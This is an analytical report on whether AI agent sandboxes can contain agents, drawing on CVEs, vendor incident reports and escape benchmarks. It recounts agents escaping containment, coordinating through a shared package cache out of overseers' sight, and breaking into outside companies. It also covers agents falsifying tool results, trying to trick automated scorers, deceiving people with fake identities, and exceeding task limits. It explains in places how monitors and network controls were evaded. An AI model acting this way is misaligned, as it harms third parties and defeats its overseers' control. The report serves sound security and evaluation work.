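| A list of forbidden operations covers everything dangerous | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report as hard to exploit |
| Project settings are only data | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor's maker fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
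| A command with a safe name is safe however the agent calls it | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it |
| Privileged services on the developer's machine are out of reach | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

In Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the check. The sandbox checked the agent when it wrote a file, but nothing checked the other program when it acted on that file. The runc and NVIDIA flaws follow the same pattern, with a container image in place of the project folder. But a runtime is one program that specialists can audit, whereas a developer's machine may have dozens of tools that trust the project folder, most of them written before coding agents existed.

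Google objected that an attacker would first have to trick a developer, or get the developer to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar replied, in The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk these agents bring. Pillar's argument is stronger when the claim is that containment cannot be bypassed. The difficulty of an attack is a good reason to fix something else first, but even a difficult bypass disproves that claim. It is also strange to rely on developers not trusting a poisoned project, since they routinely use coding agents on unfamiliar ones.

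The series is limited as evidence because Pillar published its successes without saying how many attempts failed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Pillar also sells a remedy for the problem it describes. However, the vendors accepted the findings. In *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, Karliner (2026) counts more than nine vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities across the seven reports, and treats OpenAI's July disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment as an eighth example.

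Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026), researchers at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, report a similar result in *Bad Vibes*. They report breaking coding agents 70 times with the same bugs, in areas including running commands, handling files and sandboxing. This repetition suggests that the makers of these products share design habits, and that a new coding agent is likely to have the same weaknesses if no one has tested it for them.

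### Why the number of flaws is a poor score

CVE counts are a poor way to compare products because they depend partly on where researchers look. The advisories credit Lei Wang, a researcher at Huawei, with helping to find two of the three runc flaws from November 2025 and with finding the way around NVIDIA's fix. If Wang had spent those months on something else, runc and the NVIDIA toolkit might have had fewer recorded flaws without being any safer.

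A clean record can last a long time for the same reason. The SCTP flaw was in Linux for 18 years before it was disclosed, and until then a count of published flaws would have missed it. A small vendor whose sandbox has no CVEs may have excellent code, or it may never have attracted a competent attacker. To tell which, a buyer needs to know who examined the product, for how long and with what access.

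Counts also depend on what each project classifies as a flaw. While preparing the 2025 advisory, Sarai contacted the maintainers of other runtimes. crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws, and their maintainers were preparing patches. LXC appeared to have some similar bugs, but its maintainers consider a container fundamentally insecure unless it separates the container's users from the host's, so they don't count escapes from containers without that separation as security issues. LXC's record will therefore look better than runc's for the same kind of bug, though its policy is arguably more honest.

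Severity scores vary too. Sarai scored each of the three runc flaws at 7.3 for runc itself and warned that scores for Docker or Kubernetes would probably be much higher. *RHSA-2025:20957* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, lists Red Hat's fix for the same flaws with a score of 8.2.

Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says more than 40,000 CVEs were assigned in 2025. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* gives figures from the United States government's catalogue for the same year: about 400 newly exploited flaws, of which around 40 were zero-days when attackers first used them. That is roughly one flaw newly known to be exploited for every hundred published. The ratio is only a rough guide, because attackers may first use a flaw years after its publication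 and some attacks go unnoticed. It also covers all software, and a flaw that breaks a sandbox is worth more to an attacker than most.

Old flaws do not refute a current claim either. The 2019 runc flaws are weak evidence against a vendor that runs the latest version, except where a fix was incomplete. Two fixes covered here were incomplete, one in runc and one in NVIDIA's toolkit. After the 2025 reports, runc's maintainers audited every place where the program writes data and found no more problematic writes. Seven months later, Sarai disclosed the path-handling flaw in a different part of the set-up code. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the vendor has looked for the whole class of flaw, because a list of closed CVE numbers does not show this.

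Two people separately found the third runc flaw of 2025, and after the first report of the June 2026 flaw, three more people reported the same underlying problem. If several researchers can find a flaw within a short time, an attacker could also have found it and kept quiet.

### Containers as a security boundary

The record does support some caution about shared kernels, and AWS, one of the largest sellers of container services, already acts on it. TechNadu's *Critical runC Flaws Expose Docker and Kubernetes to Container Escape, Fixes Available* quotes AWS's response to the 2025 flaws: "AWS does not consider containers a security boundary". AWS says the flaws created no risk between customers because it doesn't use containers to isolate them from each other. Its practice is a strong argument against relying on an ordinary container alone for a hostile workload.

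Virtual machines are usually ranked above containers. *MID-015*, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, explains that a kernel typically exposes more to an attacker than a hypervisor does. MITRE adds that a designer can use containers and virtual machines together.

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's scale of isolation for computing, which runs from an agent that works alongside other workloads with no isolation up to dedicated hardware. An ordinary container on a shared machine falls between the two. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration, because an agent might find and exploit a weakness in them. For particularly high-risk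 work, it considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice.

That last recommendation fits the record well. Stronger isolation of the processor and memory would not have closed most of the routes that Pillar found, since the agent's files still reached trusted programs on the host. Using a disconnected machine that the developer doesn't use for other work removes the network and many of those programs.

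### How long patches take

Fixes for the runc flaws of November 2025 reached users at different times. The maintainers told vendors privately on 16 October and published on 5 November, which gave vendors 20 days to prepare. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) is dated 4 November. The Red Hat fix listed by OSV came out on 12 November, the day AWS planned to make updated machine images its default. AlmaLinux, a free system built to match Red Hat's, released its fix on 19 November, according to *ALSA-2025:20957* (2025), two weeks after the three container escapes were described publicly.

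Ubuntu's quick update caused new faults in runc, which Ubuntu corrected on 24 November (*USN-7851-2*, 2025). Many companies test a patch before installing it everywhere because of experiences like this. Kernel fixes take even longer because the machine has to restart before the new kernel takes effect, as Aqua Security notes.

It also matters who is responsible for applying a fix. When AWS last updated its containerd bulletin, on 22 June 2026, it was still rolling out fixes for customers of its managed services. Customers who ran their own containerd had to upgrade it themselves, and an auditor could not tell from the bulletin whether they had.

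Patch delay affects how a vendor should word its claim. The OpenShell statement set out earlier excludes attackers with a kernel zero-day. An attacker who uses a publicly disclosed kernel flaw on an unpatched host does not have a zero-day, so the claim covers that attacker, and a successful attack would make it false. A vendor making such a claim needs to commit to installing public fixes on every host within a set number of days, and to keep records showing that it did.

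## Reported failures of AI containment

Security advisories describe what an attacker could do with a flaw, but in 2026 several AI companies also reported what their own agents had done when a boundary failed or turned out not to exist. Most of these incidents happened during tests of hacking skill. Companies switch off many safeguards for such tests to measure everything a model can do, which leaves containment as almost the only protection for other people's computers.

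### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the intended boundary. Each run had its own container, and separate controls limited what the container could reach on the network. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory, JFrog's package service, inside its research environment. Containers got their packages from Artifactory rather than directly from public registries. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules.

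This design assumed that Artifactory would only supply packages to agents, and that agents in separate containers could not affect one another. But Artifactory could connect to the outside world, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which also let them leave files in Artifactory.

An agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board, or a storage channel in Lampson's terms. The shared credential was enough for this, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

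By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the team "did nothing about it". On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test need not stop.

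OpenAI acted only after Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again. The rebuild, like NVIDIA's first patch for its container toolkit, closed particular routes without changing the assumption behind them.

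On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory. The controls worked on the route they covered, but they did not meet Anderson's second requirement, that they always be invoked.

Agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator access across several clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 of the processes that serve datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

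Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. It did not connect the break-in to its agents until 20 July, when it followed up an alert about its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. By then, agents had also used a published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container inside OpenAI's infrastructure and take over the machine running it. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching that flaw, which was already weeks old. A claim that escaping the container required a kernel zero-day would have been false on that machine.

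OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment, required a microVM for every workload there and initially denied all outbound connections. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity. Its longer-term changes include adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, adding controls that prevent a compromised service from loosening its own network limits, and having its own models regularly attack the environment. Removing Artifactory closed the route through it. The microVMs strengthen the boundary between an agent and its host, but they wouldn't have closed that route.

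OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI, within a scope agreed with the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board, but those that did could share every route they found.

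The agents that joined usually had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent that can finish its task by the intended route has little reason to probe the sandbox, so months of solvable tasks test the sandbox much less than a few days of impossible ones. A vendor's clean record is therefore weaker evidence if its agents mostly had tasks they could solve.

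OpenAI writes that the agents attacked because they wanted to find solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently always as small tests, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators received different records from the ones the graders and monitors use. An auditor who relies on activity logs should therefore ask whether the agent can access the software that writes them.

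### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and describes three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests.

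| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application |
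| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

None of these models had to bypass any safeguard to reach the internet, because nobody had disconnected the machines. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until the review in July. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An engineer could have found the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that there is no internet, which may be false.

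The first reports were also wrong about the models' part in the incidents. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's own disposition to behave well), because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the cause is the same for someone judging containment.

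Anthropic also searched its own recent evaluations of unreleased models. It found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these had led to the compromise of an outside system. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the sandbox to reach something forbidden outside.

In October Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the behaviour into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and working around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and considers them significantly less severe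 than the earlier incidents.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had orders not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

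A list of forbidden actions failed here because it left out actions nobody had anticipated, as happened with one of the coding agents that Pillar Security broke. These instructions also weren't containment in the strict sense, because nothing on the network would have enforced even the rules the list did include. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

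### Other developers and testers

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Indian Express called this a breakout, while Green writes that Google "coaxed" Gemini into attacking some websites. The difference matters because a model that attacks the targets its testers give it may have had no boundary to break through.

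In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), agents in the incident used fake human identities to deceive people. No sandbox flaw was necessary, because AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet and had to rely on it to stay within the limits of the exercise.

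### Claude Cowork and the approved domain

The leak that wal.sh recounts happened in Claude Cowork, where Claude sent a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and its allowlist has to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. A malicious file carried a key to the attacker's account, and the proxy checked only the destination of the upload, so it allowed the upload.

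The mistake was to assume that approving a destination also determines who receives the data. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because it permits everything an agent can do through that service, including uploading data to strangers' accounts. The fix is a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic says the proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Since the check runs alongside the code it restricts, a buyer should ask whether an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine could alter it.

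OpenAI made much the same mistake with Artifactory, which was an approved destination, by not limiting everything an agent could make it do. The OpenShell statement set out earlier has a similar gap. If the policy includes a package service that can itself connect to the internet, an agent could send data out through that service and the statement would still be true. A vendor should therefore say what an agent can do at each permitted destination and whether that destination can connect to others.

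### Bad sandboxes or a limit of sandboxing

Some security engineers see nothing new in these cases. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face break-in more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals that are three decades old. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, but much of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic left a connection open, while OpenAI shared a credential among its workloads, left a published kernel flaw unpatched and continued a test after its staff had traced an alert to it. Rob Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

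Green recounts that in September OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. BeyondTrust had publicised the same kind of gap in AWS's Sandbox mode six months earlier. An engineer who had read about that case would have known to check for it.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes that containing an agent in a virtual machine "won't work", and quotes the security company Trail of Bits on its tests with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. Trail of Bits had suspected that the model would escape, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". It concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much to attack, and that even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds to the risk. This is strong evidence against a vendor that relies on a general-purpose virtual machine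 with default settings, but weaker evidence against a microVM with very few devices, because Trail of Bits objects partly to the extra features.

Capable models also make ordinary mistakes more serious. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Thousands of agents looking for a way to finish their work may soon find a misconfiguration that a human user might never have noticed.

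Green criticizes OpenAI's engineering, but in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also raises a problem that better engineering of each sandbox would not solve. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this the two halves of a computer worm, a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one. The same thing could happen among the personal agents that people use every day, with email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package cache.

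The two sides disagree less about past incidents than about what a well-built sandbox can still allow. Both could accept that a bad set-up caused Anthropic's four incidents. In the OpenAI case, agents found unknown flaws in Artifactory even after the rebuild, so patching alone would not have contained them, but OpenAI could have prevented this by giving them no live package service, as it later did. A company running tests can do the same, but this is much less practical for a company whose agents must install software, send messages and use outside services to be worth paying for. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a useful agent can work with a set of permitted services small and simple enough to analyse, as Anderson required of the reference monitor. An agent in a hacking test probably can. The Cowork case gives reason to doubt that a general office assistant can, because a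 single indispensable service was enough to leak the files.

### Who writes the reports

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible, which may want to play down negligence and may also gain from making their models look powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Anthropic's July report did list ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and one item was the judgement that Anthropic withdrew in September. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself, along with the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation.

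Outside investigators help, but the agreed scope kept Wijk and colleagues from examining whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which is what a buyer of containment would most want to know. They also had so much data that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model had misled them, but could not rule it out.

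Reports cover only the failures that somebody detected and chose to disclose. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident with Opus 4.6, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first set of incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Moody writes that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI apparently knew many months before the case became public. Strong isolation can also make failures harder to see. Companies considering Cowork asked why their security software couldn't look inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic explains that the barrier that contains Claude also blocks that software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but the logs don't let them monitor activity live.

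Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from these reports. Most don't give the total number of runs, and even a published total may not help. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. Its wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and confirmed seven such runs, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower for nearly the same events because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts of work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic did not count escape attempts in either search, so neither rate estimates how often a sandbox fails when an agent tries to get out.

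## Benchmarks, red teams and bug bounties

Incident reports rarely show how many times agents tried to escape, but testers can count the attempts because they choose the sandbox, the agent and the task. A single escape under the stated conditions refutes the claim that containment "cannot be bypassed". If every attempt fails, the claim is still unproven, but testers can estimate an upper limit on how often escapes are likely to happen. That limit applies only if later attempts resemble the ones in the test.

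An escape of this kind happened in April 2026, when Anthropic placed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a restricted environment and instructed it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher. This disproved any claim that an agent could not leave that environment, however many earlier models had failed. Another vendor's sandbox might still be sound, unless it relied on the same assumption that failed there.

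### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of ending in an escape, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failed attempts, a tester can calculate the largest *p* that would still give this result at least a 5% chance, the usual threshold. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on *p*.

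| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes this still allows in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 0.01 |

(The approximation is too rough for five trials, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

Clean trials give an upper bound on the escape rate, not an estimate of it. A sandbox with 300 clean trials may have no flaw, but it could also let 100 agents out in 10,000 sessions. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment should expect less than one escape, a tester needs about three clean trials for every session customers will run. A vendor with a million sessions a month would therefore need about three million clean trials to cover a single month.

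The formula also assumes that the tester notices every escape. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles, to 2% after 300 trials. Anthropic had this problem when its first search of its hacking tests missed the January incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search, in which a first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude then reviewed them. This search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still do that about 6% of the time. A tester can get a much better estimate of the share of escapes it notices by planting many fake ones in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

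### SandboxEscapeBench and the shelf life of a result

SandboxEscapeBench, from AISI and the University of Oxford, is the best-known public test of how well AI agents can escape a sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. Each task puts an agent in a container with a planted weakness of a known kind, ranging from careless settings to published kernel flaws. The agent must escape and read a file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no damage.

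In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task. The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well on tasks that a security professional would finish within half an hour, but no model solved any of the hardest tasks. The team soon repeated the test with newer models, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Mythos Preview was announced less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released.

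Every task in the benchmark has a way out by design, so these scores measure the models and not the security of a correctly configured sandbox. They do show that a clean test result can go out of date quickly. If a vendor's configuration contained a mistake like the harder ones in the benchmark, a test with Opus 4.5 in December 2025 might well have missed it, and a test with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would probably have found it. Anthropic was testing Mythos 5.2 by November 2026, so a vendor's results from that spring come from a weaker attacker than the ones available now.

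Some of the improvement came from a larger budget. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Marchand and colleagues found that each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same amount. They warn that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't rule out a weakness. In the first round, many attempts cost about a dollar, so a real attacker could afford far more than five attempts.

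Crashes also matter when reading a clean test report. Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, and every time the sandbox had stopped responding, usually early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That assumption has some support, since OpenAI's staff did act when Artifactory crashed. But many cloud systems restart a crashed sandbox automatically, which might give the agent another try. A crashed attempt doesn't count as clean for the rule of three, because it ended too early.

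Some models also gave up early. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, and in nearly half of all its attempts it wrote something that resembled a refusal. The paper suggests a change in training as one possible explanation. A vendor that tested its sandbox with GPT-5.2 could therefore have recorded many runs without an escape in which the model had hardly tried.

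Models also found four ways out that the benchmark's designers had not planned, two of them through default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine. The designers then closed them. Specialists building a sandbox to study escapes had overlooked a default password, so a vendor's list of routes out of its product is probably incomplete too. An escape test helps a vendor most when it finds a route missing from that list.

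SandboxEscapeBench covers only the boundary between a container and its host, not hypervisor escapes, hardware leaks or attempts to persuade people. UK AISI's *SandboxBench* is more relevant to a claim about data leaving through the network. Eight of its 15 challenges involve breaking out of a container, three require the agent to send data past a network filter, and four require it to find planted credentials. A good result on the container challenges is not evidence about the filter.

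### Siren and agents that nobody told to escape

Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, Siren never tells the agent to break out. Siren is Anthropic's test of agents doing routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with a credential, a file or a simulated internet service left just outside the boundary. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the scenarios also include "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure.

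Anthropic built 26 flawed environments and combined them with tasks and tempters into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so that every model faced the same test. The environments include gVisor and virtual machines as well as ordinary containers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). A hardened outer sandbox keeps the agents away from real systems. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that its products add.

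Siren counts reaching outside separately from "misaligned use", which means using what was there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The rate of reaching outside matters more for judging containment, because an agent that looks outside and then behaves well has still crossed the boundary. News coverage has mostly treated the low rates of misaligned use as the good news, which is fair for judging the models.

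Anthropic also measured what reduces the behaviour. Models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules. One rule told the model to stop and say so when a task needed something it had not been given. A tool for reporting weaknesses lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Removing pressure from deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Such instructions are common in real deployments, so a customer who adds them may see quite different behaviour from what a vendor saw in its tests.

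A further safeguard, Anthropic's auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them offline. In a replay, though, the agent can't respond to being blocked. A live agent might try something else, as many of the agents in the OpenAI incident did.

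Combining the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode brought the rate of reaching outside down to 3.7% or less for every model, and five of the six showed no misaligned use. Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic had deliberately put holes in all the walls. According to 杨, Anthropic says that these measures do not replace correct configuration and patching, and that the rates should not be read as the risk in real use.

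The zeros are also weaker evidence than zeros from 1,700 independent scenarios would be, because the scenarios are variations on 26 environments, and an agent that behaves well in one variation will probably behave well in similar ones. If all 1,700 scenarios were independent, zero cases would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the rate. If only the environments were independent, the bound would be about 11%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how similar the scenarios are.

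### Tests that the model may recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. When testers tell a model to escape, this matters only if the model deliberately underperforms. It matters much more for Siren, which tries to observe what a model does when left alone. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), Siren developer Oscar O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that also holds for Siren, its measured rates of misbehaviour are too high.

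When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Testers can measure evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both whether models would sabotage safety research and how well they could distinguish a test from real use. If a report includes only the sabotage results, readers can't tell how well the model could recognise a test.

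Training raises a similar doubt. O'Rahilly says that Anthropic has added material on this behaviour to its models' training, and that this could be a driving factor in the improvement. A model may therefore have learned to behave well in scenarios that look like Siren, but not more generally. A separate Anthropic escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios provides some evidence against this. Faisal reports a similar fall in the share of scenarios in which the model used outside material, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic designed both tests, so one designed by somebody else would be more convincing.

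### The ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's *Incident Report* records the widely repeated figure that AI agents took unauthorised action online in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet for these tests, which it ran in July 2026 with seven models on two simulated networks. It afterwards found 19 unauthorised actions in those ten runs.

Ten out of 122 runs is about 8%, but that average doesn't describe any of the models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten in 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other one in 35. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined, which is too few to rule out a rate of 6% or 7% even if all five behaved alike.

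The runs also influenced one another. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these messages. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Some agents overstepped even with correct instructions, but the 8% is partly a result of the testers' mistake.

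For a containment claim, the most useful fact in the report is that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. The agents already had internet access, so they had little reason to attack it. "No sandbox escapes in 122 runs" would therefore be true but would reveal almost nothing about how secure the sandbox is. A report has to state the number of escape attempts as well as the number of runs.

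The institute's security team raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, because general monitoring had detected traffic passing through an anonymity network. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It now plans to watch evaluations as they run, to require a justification for any internet access, and to check that each task has a permitted solution.

### Attackers who choose where to look

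The rule of three assumes that escapes are rare and occur at random at a steady rate, much like manufacturing defects. This is a reasonable model of accidents, such as an ordinary agent getting through a gap while looking for a missing file, but only if the trials resemble the sessions. btw.media objects to turning Anthropic's incidents into a percentage because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

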